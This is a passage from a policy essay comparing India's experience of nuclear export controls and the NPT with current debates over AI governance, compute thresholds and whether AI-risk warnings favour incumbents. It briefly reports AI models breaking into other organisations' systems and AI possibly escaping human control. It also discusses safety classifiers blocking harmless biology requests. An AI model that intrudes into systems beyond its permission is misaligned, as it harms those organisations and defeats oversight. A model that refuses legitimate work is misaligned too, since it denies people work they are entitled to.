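India's 1974 nuclear test led to the export controls. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion, but Canada felt cheated and ended nuclear cooperation. In 1975 the main exporting countries began meeting in London, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). They drew up common rules on nuclear sales, which the IAEA published in 1978. In 1992 the group agreed to require buyers of reactors and fuel, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India couldn't do that and keep a weapons programme.

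Earlier contracts gave India little protection. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to the Tarapur power station for thirty years. In 1978 Congress made full inspection a condition of such exports, and within a few years American deliveries had stopped.

Technology denial also extended to computing and space. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer because it could help design weapons, and offered a less powerful one for weather forecasting. India set up its own computing centre in 1988 and had a parallel supercomputer, PARAM 8000, by 1991. That year the Indian space agency ordered cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and can lift heavy satellites, from a Soviet company, along with the technology to make them. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both the agency and the company under its rules against the spread of missiles.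 Russia then sold India the engines but not the technology to make them, and India did not successfully fly its own cryogenic engine until January 2014.

Indians often tell these two stories together as proof that denial made the country self-reliant. PARAM came quickly because its designers could link many ordinary processors bought abroad, but the rocket engineers had no such substitute and needed about twenty years. An Indian AI laboratory cut off from advanced chips would be closer to the rocket engineers' position, since the chips are what the exporters control.

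In 1996 India refused to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it at the UN General Assembly. India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. The Security Council condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests in Resolution 1172 and restated that neither country could count as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

Ten years later, in September 2008, the NSG exempted India from the full-inspection rule after heavy American lobbying. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, continue its moratorium on testing and follow the group's export rules, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. It has since joined three of the four main export-control groups, so it now helps run the kind of controls that were once used to deny it rocket engines. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar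 Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. China has kept it out of the fourth, the NSG itself, arguing that members should belong to the NPT.

### Jaswant Singh on "nuclear apartheid"

The best-known statement of the Indian grievance is Jaswant Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* four months after India's nuclear tests. Singh was then an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and soon became foreign minister.

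He began by listing India's proposals: an end to nuclear testing in 1954, a nonproliferation treaty without discrimination in 1965, a ban on using nuclear weapons in 1978, a freeze in 1982 and their phased elimination in 1988. The nuclear powers rejected most of them. Even so, he wrote, India could have accepted keeping its nuclear option undeclared as long as the world had not formally accepted nuclear weapons, but the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 ended that possibility. The test-ban treaty then made matters worse, because a late addition prevented it from taking effect unless India and 43 other countries joined. Meanwhile, China helped Pakistan with nuclear technology and suffered no real penalty.

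When Jaswant Singh used the word "apartheid", he was thinking mainly of protection. Most of Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia were covered by a nuclear deterrent, and China had its own, which left out only Africa and southern Asia. The term now usually refers to the NPT's division of its members into nuclear and non-nuclear states, which is a slightly different complaint. A country that objects to this division will want to build the forbidden technology itself, while one that objects to being unprotected might accept another country's guarantee if it could find a reliable one.

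At the end of his essay, the part that matters most for AI, Jaswant Singh denied that nuclear status was something "for others to grant", since a country either had the weapons or did not. India had shown that it had them, and was now willing to make its halt to testing legally binding and to negotiate an end to the production of bomb material. "Restraint, however, has to arise from strength," he wrote. India had rejected the test ban while its nuclear option was undeclared, but two years later, as a declared nuclear power, it offered to accept the ban's main obligation.

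Other South Asians disputed this account at the time. A critic in Himal Southasian argued that better relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had made India safer than ten years before, and that the government was abandoning its own doctrine that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the tests partly to a new consensus on security and partly to a public desire for recognition.

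In *The Pralay Mythology*, a debate in Outlook India, one speaker said that India could have got the goal of disarmament into the test ban treaty if it had tried harder in Geneva, but that "we had no intention of going along" with the treaty. If so, discrimination was a real grievance but also a convenient reason to reject a treaty India did not intend to join. When an Indian official calls an AI agreement discriminatory, it may therefore be useful to ask which changes would persuade India to sign.

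### Build first, sign later

Some Indian writers conclude from this history that safety rules freeze the hierarchy that exists when governments sign them, so India should acquire the technology first. Bharat Karnad, who helped draft India's nuclear doctrine, holds the most uncompromising version of this view. In *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes* (Karnad 2023), he dismisses summit diplomacy as cosmetic and says that India will remain a "supplicant" until it has proper thermonuclear weapons and shows that it is willing to undermine the nuclear order. His remedy concerns bombs and missiles, but his reasoning would easily apply to any technology that great powers want to ration.

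*Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?*, a column in Basis Point Insight, applies a similar argument directly to AI. It calls for the United States and China to negotiate limits on AI, as Washington and Moscow did on missiles. It warns that the two countries, left alone, might see the need only after AI has escaped human control. It argues that other countries should therefore intervene, but that no one will listen to them until they have capable models of their own. A writer who takes loss of control seriously can therefore still want India to build more AI.

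The missile talks are an awkward example, however, because Britain, France and China all had nuclear weapons when the talks opened in 1969, and none of them took part. The two superpowers negotiated because each had enough missiles to destroy the other. By that standard, an Indian model somewhat behind the American and Chinese ones would not earn India a place in AI talks.

Some security writers are less specific about what India would gain from AI capability. In *The Great AI Race* (Pant 2026), Harsh Pant of the Observer Research Foundation compares AI with nuclear technology during the Cold War and says that India must decide whether it "writes the code, or lives by it". In *The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence* (Rajan 2025), Pavithran Rajan, a military veteran, warns of "unchecked digital imperialism" if India does not take an independent path. In *India's AI Moment* (Saran 2026),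 Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser, calls for the country to move from "AI for All" to AI for sovereignty, science and security. All three slogans imply that capability comes first, though none is an argument against safety rules.

The 2008 waiver is the best evidence for this school. India defied the nonproliferation rules, built the bomb and waited, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group eventually exempted it from its export rules. But Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the same month as India, and never got a waiver. India also had a large market, a good record of not selling nuclear technology to others, and an American government that wanted a counterweight to China. Those advantages explain why India got the waiver much better than the bomb does, though the bomb was why it needed one.

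India also waited thirty-four years between its first test and the waiver, and for most of that time its reactors were short of foreign technology and fuel. People who think superintelligence may arrive within a few years would say there is no time for a comparable delay over AI. Those who expect slower progress can more reasonably advise India to hold out for better terms.

Building first would also require India to keep paying to stay at the front, because a frontier model falls behind within months, whereas a working bomb remains a deterrent for decades. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) examined the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates and concluded that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, though they need not depend on either the United States or China. India can build useful models with partial sovereignty, but it would negotiate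 as a respectable second-rank power.

### Raja Mohan's case against posturing

C. Raja Mohan, a contributing editor of *The Indian Express* and one of India's most widely read foreign-policy columnists, argued in two columns for the newspaper that India did much of the damage to itself. The first appeared in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. Vajiram and Ravi's *Why India Cannot Afford to Repeat Its Nuclear Weapons Mistakes with AI* (2023) summarises it for civil-service examination candidates, so some future officials will have read his view before they join the government.

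He drew three lessons from the nuclear experience. The first was that idealism had hurt India. India's constant demand for the elimination of nuclear weapons by a fixed date kept it from thinking clearly about what the weapons were for, and its policy of keeping the nuclear option open without exercising it did the country heavy political and economic damage. He was glad to see no such idealism in India's approach to AI.

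The second lesson was to maintain the partnership with the United States. Raja Mohan retold former foreign secretary Maharaj Krishna Rasgotra's story that President Kennedy sent a handwritten note in the early 1960s offering to help India get the bomb before China did. India did not take up the offer, and Raja Mohan thought it nearly wasted another chance after 2005, when leaders of the ruling Congress party hesitated over the civil nuclear agreement with Washington.

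His third lesson was that India should not look for a "third way" in technology. He argued that countries can apply science differently but there is no such thing as Indian physics, and that political posturing in the 1970s had set India back badly. He wanted stronger domestic capability and a larger role for private companies, which lead AI research in the West as governments once led nuclear research.

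Raja Mohan wrote that AI threatened an even bigger catastrophe than nuclear weapons, with machines taking over from humanity. Yet none of his lessons was about preventing that, and he observed that earlier calls for a freeze had not slowed the technology. He had once been more interested in rules, suggesting in *AI Rules* (Mohan 2017) that it might not be too soon to revise Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, the first of which forbids them to harm people.

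The second column, *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* (Mohan 2026), came out on 17 February 2026, during the Delhi summit, and a blog reprinted it as *The Bhabha Blueprint*. In it, Raja Mohan finds an example to follow in Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear programme. Bhabha presided over the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva in 1955. He argued that atomic energy could help poor countries leap ahead, at a time when few people thought they should have advanced technology. According to Raja Mohan, he also understood that only countries with real capability can shape international rules, and he got help from the United States, Canada, Britain and France to build that capability.

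India's nuclear effort lost direction after Bhabha and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru died in the mid-1960s. By the mid-1970s India was isolated, its domestic programme had stagnated, and it could do little for other developing countries. China and South Korea started civilian nuclear power much later but now dominate reactor exports to the Global South. To avoid a repeat with AI, Raja Mohan wants India to expand its computing capacity, train more people, deepen its partnerships, especially with the United States, and contribute to global rules from practical experience rather than "mushy rhetoric". He adds that a large share of the Global South's people live in India, so AI that speeds up Indian development would also help the Global South.

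Raja Mohan's tone is warmer than in 2023, when he was mostly relieved to see idealism gone. He now wants to combine universalism with national interest. Three days later, in *Modi and Trump, in different ways, reshape global discourse on AI* (Mohan 2026), he treated the summit as a significant shift in the global debate. As host, India won 90-odd endorsements for its own vocabulary and had arguably found a sort of third way after all, although the text was voluntary and required very little of its signatories.

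Bhabha is a more complicated model than the column suggests. In January 1958, while Nehru was promising never to use nuclear science for war, Bhabha told the British physicist Patrick Blackett that he hoped to develop nuclear weapons, according to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*. He also made sure that Indians could produce the fuel rods for the Canadian-supplied reactor, so that Canada would have no claim on its plutonium, which India later used in the 1974 test. The cooperation that Raja Mohan admires therefore led fairly directly to the controls he regrets. An American official deciding whether to share powerful AI with a friendly country might remember Canada's experience.

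South Korea is a difficult comparison for a similar reason. It joined the NPT in 1975 and gave up a secret weapons programme under American pressure, and its reactor industry grew with foreign help that India could not get. India's isolation may have been partly due to posturing, as Raja Mohan says, but much of it came from keeping the bomb. An Indian who thinks the bomb was worth the isolation can accept his facts and still prefer to build first.

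Raja Mohan's advice about AI holds up better than this part of the history. India has no AI equivalent of a bomb programme that would force it to choose between independence and foreign chips, so it can work with American companies and train its own engineers at the same time. Writers who favour Indian exceptionalism have so far offered less detail. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment on a safety institute, Rudra Chaudhuri treats India's habit of not doing things the way it "ought" to as an advantage. Policy Circle's *India could lead a third way in AI governance* explicitly recommends the third way that Raja Mohan warns against. That approach would be useful if it produced cheap models in Indian languages, but it could instead produce only another declaration.

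### Keeping the useful parts

Shyam Saran, foreign secretary from 2004 to 2006 and later the prime minister's envoy in the negotiations that led to the waiver, worries about the hierarchy but does not conclude that India should stay out until it has caught up. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence on Geopolitics*, a review in India's World of his article in the journal *Horizons*, reports that he fears the leading powers will respond to AI's dangers with restrictive arrangements that echo the NPT. He wants developing countries to press for a "genuinely multilateral AI regime" with common safety standards, auditing, verification and human oversight. He also takes the extreme risk seriously, calling the prospect of a system that pursues goals beyond human control a "threshold moment" for our species.

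His position is close to the one India took in 1965, when it wanted a nonproliferation treaty but not the one it got. It has the same weakness, because a coalition of countries without frontier models would have to persuade the two countries that have them, and India could not make the nuclear powers accept a balanced treaty. Waslekar's inverse NPT faces this difficulty even more acutely.

Ishoo Ratna Srivastav, an Indian railway officer studying public policy in Singapore, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same treaty. In *Global AI framework* (Srivastav 2025), he calls the NPT imperfect but credits it with a working system for monitoring, compliance and the peaceful use of nuclear technology. He doesn't mention that India refused to join it. For AI, he would combine the NPT model with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, and give developing countries a real say.

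Sanaa Alvira of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation argues in *Memo from New York* (Alvira 2026) that India has gained something from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it rejects. The memo followed the treaty's review conference, which ended in May without agreement for the third time in a row. India would be less safe with twenty nuclear-armed countries in the world than with nine, however unfairly the treaty chose the five it recognises. Similarly, an AI agreement that prevented most actors from gaining the ability to design pathogens could protect Indians even if it favoured the incumbents. People who complain about hierarchy tend to miss this because they compare India's position with America's, not with what it would be without any rules.

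Amandeep Singh Gill has worked on nuclear technology and AI for longer than almost any other Indian. He was ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2016 to 2018, chaired the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and became the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology in 2022. In the Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023), he said that traditional arms control methods "may not work in this space". One reason he gave was that AI keeps changing. If a medical algorithm keeps learning after a regulator approves it, someone has to decide when it needs approval again, and the same applies to a weapon.

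He preferred to start with principles and add to them. In 2018 his group of 125 countries agreed on ten, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. The principles could influence designers sooner because governments did not have to negotiate a treaty first, but he admitted there was hardly any way to check whether anyone followed them.

Gill did find one nuclear precedent worth copying. American engineers developed electronic locks, called permissive action links, to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and the United States let the Soviet Union learn about them because an accident on either side would have hurt both. The AI equivalent would be for a leading company to tell its rivals, including Chinese ones, how it keeps its models under control. India would benefit without having to take part in any negotiation. This is perhaps the most useful idea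 anyone in this group has taken from nuclear history, though Gill was speaking as a UN official, so it isn't evidence of Indian policy.

*India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch nuclear weapons*, a ThePrint article that the Takshashila Institution republished in 2023, proposed a unilateral pledge much like India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Foreign Secretary Misri came close to such a pledge in Geneva in February 2026, when he gave an assurance about human control. In the same speech, he described a national framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, according to News On AIR (2026).

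India's votes at the UN are harder to reconcile with the view of India as an excluded country. It told the Security Council that countries should settle arms control in "an inclusive and transparent manner", and it supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI in general, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN. But in 2025 it abstained on the resolution about AI in nuclear command. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that China and Pakistan also abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. India, like the other eight nuclear-armed states, declined to support rules that most non-nuclear countries wanted.

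### Where the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear and AI technology are both dual-use, and their peaceful and dangerous uses share many of the same steps. A reactor can make electricity or plutonium, and the same chips can train a model to find new antibiotics or new toxins. An exporter who wants to prevent the dangerous use will nearly always obstruct the peaceful one, as India found when it tried to buy a supercomputer.

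A few suppliers control the essential equipment for AI, as they do for nuclear technology. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Shyam Saran counts chips, data centres, electricity, water and skilled engineers among the "chokepoints" of AI. A handful of governments could therefore coordinate an export ban about as easily as the nuclear exporters did in London.

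The United States has moved to restrict AI exports to India, as it once restricted nuclear exports. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three groups for sales of AI chips and put India in the middle one, with a cap on what it could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. In June 2026, after Washington restricted access to Anthropic's models, Indian officials said the United States had promised India continued access (Seth 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). That promise is useful, but it is weaker than the Tarapur fuel contract, which did not survive a change in American law.

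### Where it breaks down

Governments built all the early nuclear weapons and can sign treaties about their own arsenals, whereas frontier AI is built by private companies that want as many customers as possible. The NPT powers never offered to sell India a bomb, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell Indians access to most of what their best released models can do. A school in Bihar can benefit from a model that India doesn't own. This weakens the charge of apartheid in ordinary times, although the charge would be strong again if a foreign government cut off the service.

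Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA designs its accounting to detect the loss of eight kilograms, which it treats as roughly enough to make a bomb. An AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original. Sarvam's largest model, with 105 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up about 210 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. The Peace Research Center Prague considers computing power the most tangible part of AI for regulators, because it requires physical chips. But chip controls affect the training of new models much more than the use of models that people have already downloaded.

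Verification therefore has to come first. In Gill's interview, his co-host Anja Kaspersen, a former UN disarmament official, said that arms negotiators normally agree on what to restrict and then work out how to check it. She thought that with AI, governments can agree only on what they already know how to verify. That would rule out many of the promises people want most, such as not training a deceptive system.

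The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff for recognizing nuclear-weapon states was arbitrary but easy to apply, because seismographs can record a nuclear explosion. AI has no comparable event. Regulators can set a compute threshold, but developers need less computing each year to reach the same ability, so models at any fixed threshold soon become more capable. Possession is just as hard to establish. India proved its nuclear capability in a day by exploding a device, while a company that claims to have a frontier model has to argue from benchmarks, and other models may surpass it within a year.

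A threshold based on capability or computing power partly answers the Indian fear of a permanent hierarchy, because anyone who can reach it can join the top tier. An AI equivalent of the NPT would license only developers that had trained a sufficiently large model before some date, and forbid everyone else to try. No government appears to have proposed that. Licences could still produce much the same result if only the incumbents could afford the required tests, so Indian negotiators would do well to examine the cost of compliance as closely as the definitions.

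Foreign critics object to the nuclear analogy on broader grounds. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, thought it was distorting the conversation about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a general-purpose technology is fundamentally unlike nuclear power. That argument is right for most AI but less convincing for the few models that could help with weapons, which are usually the subject of proposals for nuclear-style control.

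The deepest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is the risk of losing control. Jaswant Singh could fairly ask why deterrence should work in the West but not in India, because a nuclear weapon protects whoever owns it. An AI system that its developers cannot control protects nobody, including the country that built it, so an equal right to build one would be worth very little. Indians who doubt that people will lose control of AI, as Ravindran does, can consistently keep making the older argument about equality, but those who accept the danger need a different argument.

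## The view that risk arguments protect the leading AI companies and states

Indian critics of the nuclear order said that its rules favoured the countries that already had the bomb. Some Indians now suspect that warnings about AI favour the companies and states that already lead in frontier AI. The strong version of this claim is that the leaders exaggerate the danger to keep others out, while the weaker version is that the safety rules they want would favour them even if they are sincere.

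India has good reason to discount the warnings if the strong claim is true. If only the weaker claim is true, India should take them seriously and bargain hard over the rules. The strong claim is harder to test because outsiders can only guess at motives, whereas anyone can read a proposed rule and work out whom it would burden.

### Few Indians make the strong claim in full

The clearest version of the strong claim comes from David Sacks, an American investor who has advised President Trump on AI. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks had accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture". He meant that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

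No prominent Indian appears to have made the charge so fully. Indian sceptics more often accuse the companies of hype or hypocrisy. The Business Standard editorial *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) dismissed the leaders' support for a slowdown as little more than "performative virtue signalling", though it welcomed their recognition of the risk. It pointed to the money involved, saying that the major AI companies had issued about $320 billion in bonds during the year, equal to 68 per cent of new long-term borrowing by the US Treasury, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $2 trillion.

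The newspaper's criticism is nearly the reverse of Sacks's, since he thinks the companies want strict rules and the newspaper doubts that they will slow down at all. Companies that break a promise of restraint may be dishonest, but their promise doesn't shut anyone out of the market.

*India's AI Opportunity Lies In What It Chooses To Not Do* (Abhivardhan and Jha, 2026) comes closer to the strong claim. Abhivardhan heads the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, and Arunima Jha is an advocate at the Bombay High Court. They argue that American "safety alarmism" and investment hype feed each other. Advocacy groups popularised the idea of existential risk, and startups then treated AI safety as "a business proposition". American companies also insisted that capable AI needed enormous computing power and exclusive data, until cheap Chinese models showed otherwise. That belief could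 discourage newcomers, but Abhivardhan and Jha do not show that anyone spread it for that purpose.

They also complain that the BRICS countries adopted the language of artificial general intelligence in their July 2025 declaration. But most BRICS members, including India, have no lead in AI to protect, which rather weakens the idea that such language serves the leading companies and states.

Later events have weakened their technical case. In February 2026 they wrote that the hype was deflating and that language models were approaching saturation. By September, OpenAI's agents had solved a decades-old mathematics problem within hours, according to Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*. It is still reasonable, though, for them to ask safety researchers to define each risk, quantify it where possible, and check that a benchmark measures what it is supposed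 to measure.

No serving Indian official appears to have made the strong claim on record. The closest is a remark by Rajeev Chandrasekhar in 2023, when he was a minister and Altman was proposing an international AI agency. *Sam Altman meets PM Modi* (Das, 2023) reports that Chandrasekhar called Altman a smart man, said that India had "some smart brains" too, and wished any future "United Nations of AI" more power. He added that such a body would not stop India from doing what was right for its own citizens. He was asserting India's independence but didn't accuse Altman of bad faith. Officials who want these companies to invest in India have a reason to keep any suspicions private, so the lack of a public accusation is weak evidence of what they believe.

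### Self-interested warnings can be true

Samrat X and Sharma (2026) gave the best Indian answer to the strong claim in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, an article for the news site Newslaundry. They describe a public divided between people who think AI may kill everyone, people who think the company bosses are fooling everyone, and people who don't know. They propose a fourth camp for people who think the bosses may be trying to fool us and AI may kill us anyway.

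If a speaker benefits from a warning, that is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Fire is a real danger, even though companies that sell fire alarms benefit from people's fear of it.

Samrat X and Sharma's other evidence comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. Asked about a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade, he told the BBC that it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one. They conclude that researchers and industry leaders broadly agree that superintelligent AI could escape human control. This overstates the agreement, because many people, including Balaraman Ravindran at IIT Madras, remain doubtful.

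The strong claim is still hard to reconcile with some of the people who warn about AI risk and with some of the companies' admissions. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no product to protect. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is a university scientist. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic when he issued his warning, so it is unlikely to have been marketing. Anthropic and OpenAI have also admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems.

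An essay in The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy* accepts that superintelligent models pose an existential threat, but also accuses big technology firms and governments eager for growth of using fear to persuade countries to adopt AI. Fear of being left behind probably helps companies win Indian customers more than fear of extinction does.

### Protection from regulators

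Critics of corporate power suspect that talk of extreme risk protects the leading companies from governments, whether or not it protects them from new competitors. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, written for the AI Now Institute in New York, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) argue that the summits have given legitimacy to voluntary promises about a narrow range of future dangers. They say these promises create an impression of progress while companies carry on as before and governments neglect labour, competition and children's safety.

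The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group in Delhi, takes a similar view in *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), a report with an American partner, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. The two groups call the existential-risk narrative speculative and report the criticism that it has drawn attention away from present harms. They also warn that the summits could become venues for industry lobbying. They say a few companies in the Global North monopolise the chips, data and models that AI development requires.

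These critics share an opponent with Abhivardhan and Jha, but they want binding rules, while the two lawyers admire India's light, case-by-case approach. Their criticism also conflicts with Sacks's, because a company can't easily use the same proposal both to escape regulation and to stifle its rivals with it.

The complaint about voluntary promises applied well to the 2024 Seoul summit, where companies chose their own risk limits. It applies less to Anthropic in 2026, because the company now asks for binding law. OpenAI and others could still prefer voluntary promises, and the only new company commitments at the Delhi summit were voluntary.

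### "Totally hopeless"

Indians discussing the arrogance of American AI companies most often recall Altman's visit to Delhi in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google's business in the region, asked him how an Indian team might build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build applications. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". In the same answer he told Indians that they shouldn't try and that it was their job to try anyway, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Founder Reacts After Tech Mahindra CEO Accepts Dare* (2023).

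C. P. Gurnani, who then ran the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra, tweeted "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". Anandan invoked 5,000 years of Indian entrepreneurship. Altman protested that the question had been about competing with $10 million. The novelist and columnist Chetan Bhagat's version of the question also includes that sum, so the protest seems fair. In *Sam Altman isn't totally wrong* (2023), Bhagat partly agreed with Altman and gave five reasons why India lags in innovation. *Silicon Valley's elites can't be trusted with the future of AI* (Wadhwa and Gupta, 2023) was much angrier. It set Altman's remark, which it misdated to January, beside India's successful Moon landing that August, and called for an end to Silicon Valley's dominance.

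The quarrel was about talent, money and national pride, and neither Gurnani nor Anandan accused Altman of inventing a danger. But he called AI an existential risk on the same visit, apparently at the same event. Inc42's *AI An Existential Risk, Need Global Laws To Regulate The Space* reports that he said this to an Economic Times audience on 7 June and said AI needed global rules. *Sam Altman says 'hopeless' for India to train ChatGPT-like AI* (Dixit, 2023) places the exchange at a gathering organised by The Economic Times.

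Altman wanted the rules to apply to major companies like OpenAI and Google, but not to smaller ones that used open models. Both statements together might well have raised the suspicion that he hoped to shut out Indian startups, but in that case he would have had no reason to exempt them. A cynic could reply that he risked nothing by exempting companies he thought had no hope of competing.

In February 2025, Altman again told IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw that people had taken his comment out of context, but said that staying at the frontier was still expensive, according to Storyboard18. His prediction about the frontier has held so far. Krutrim, one of the best-known Indian companies to attempt a foundation model, has switched to selling cloud services, and Sarvam's models are useful but well behind the leading American ones.

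### Would a pause freeze the hierarchy?

Soon after the leaders of the American AI companies backed a slowdown in September 2026, MK supported a pause in *The Pioneer* but warned that American and Chinese companies must not use it to preserve their lead. Otherwise, he wrote, the pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

He wanted India to open talks on a temporary agreement with a fixed review date. Independent evaluators would work inside the frontier companies, with access to their training systems and incident reports. If a model crossed an agreed capability threshold, the company would have to test further or pause. In return for its support, India would seek wider access to AI, computing for public purposes and systems in local languages. Chinese President Xi Jinping had just proposed BRICS cooperation on open-source AI, so India would not be the only country making an offer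 to the others.

Whether a pause preserves the lead depends on who has to stop. If only the frontier companies stop, those behind them can keep working and narrow the gap. China would gain most, because its best open models are only some months behind, and India would gain less, because it is too far back to catch up during a short pause. If every developer has to stop where it is, MK is right that the hierarchy freezes. A pause limited to the frontier would therefore suit India better than a general one, even without the concessions on access.

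Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, doubted that the companies would stop at all, partly because of competition with China, and told Das that they "need to walk the talk". He also said that improving a technology used to require people, whereas AI now needs only infrastructure capital. That would especially hurt India, which has many more engineers than chips.

### Who pays for safety

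In The Wire, the entrepreneur and columnist Pravin Kaushal makes the best Indian case for the weaker claim. He sees no bad faith at Anthropic, but writes that "sincerity and structural advantage coexist very comfortably." He therefore argues that people should judge a safety rule by who ends up bearing the burden.

Kaushal starts with Anthropic's safeguards. In June 2026 the company released its most capable model with automated classifiers that check each request and send those about offensive hacking or certain areas of biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. A small number of vetted partners can use an unrestricted version. In its documentation, Anthropic advised against using the new model for professional biology research. As a result, Kaushal argues, people whose job is to cure disease have to apply for access to the best tool.

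Anthropic also began keeping customers' traffic for thirty days, even when it had agreed by contract to keep none. An Indian drug company might therefore have trouble complying with India's data protection law. Kaushal also expects rules written for frontier AI to become purchasing standards elsewhere, so that officials in Washington and Sacramento would influence what a hospital in Kochi may buy.

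These disadvantages are real, but Anthropic shares most of them, since its filters also make the product it sells worse. Kaushal doesn't show that Indian applicants find it harder than Americans to become vetted partners. That may well be true, since an American company can check a laboratory in Boston more easily than one in Hyderabad, but figures would make his case much stronger.

One of his remedies is good whichever side is right. He wants India's AI Safety Institute to measure how often the classifiers block harmless requests, and he wants the government to buy only from companies that publish this figure. Anthropic could keep its safeguards, and Indian biologists could see how often they block legitimate work.

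### What a compute threshold would mean for India

A compute threshold, which triggers a rule when training uses more than a set number of calculations, gives the weaker claim a test with numbers. India's public AI programme has about 38,000 GPUs. Suppose each performs 10¹⁵ calculations (FLOP) per second, roughly the top speed of an Nvidia H100 in a format that developers use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives:

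38,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach three thresholds.

| Chips working on one model | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 (a tenth of the programme) | 76 days | 2.1 years | 208 years |
| 38,000 (the whole programme) | 8 days | 76 days | 21 years |
| 48,000 (with the October 2026 bidding round) | 6 days | 60 days | 16.5 years |
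| 100,000 (the government's target for the end of 2026) | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |

Kaushal's count, from the second half of 2026, is still "over 38,000", so the target of 100,000 looks far off.

The figures for the whole programme are an upper bound on what India's public chips could do. The programme includes chips other than the H100, many of them slower. A large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, but several companies own the programme's chips and keep them in different places. Other users also want them. The first row is therefore a better guide to what one Indian developer could do, though even a tenth of the programme is a generous share.

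The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that passes it has to notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An Indian company with 3,800 good chips could reach the threshold in under three months, but these duties would apply only if it offered the model in Europe, and they would not forbid it from training the model.

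India's best-known models are probably still below 10²⁵ FLOP. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If Sarvam trained its 105-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and used every parameter for every token, it would have needed about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next generation could easily pass 10²⁵. A ban at that level would stop Indian developers just as they became capable of more ambitious work, and comparing it to technology denial would be fully justified.

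California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Krutrim's revenue in its latest financial year was 3 billion rupees, or a little over $30 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Its revenue would have to grow about fifteenfold before those duties could apply.

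Waslekar's proposed cap is an outright ban, set at 10²⁸ FLOP. India's whole programme would take 21 years to reach it, while the 850,000 chips that he and his colleagues count in the United States would take about eleven months at the same speed per chip. A ban can therefore favour India, even though a reporting rule can burden it slightly. Whether a threshold protects incumbents depends on where it is set and what happens to a developer who crosses it.

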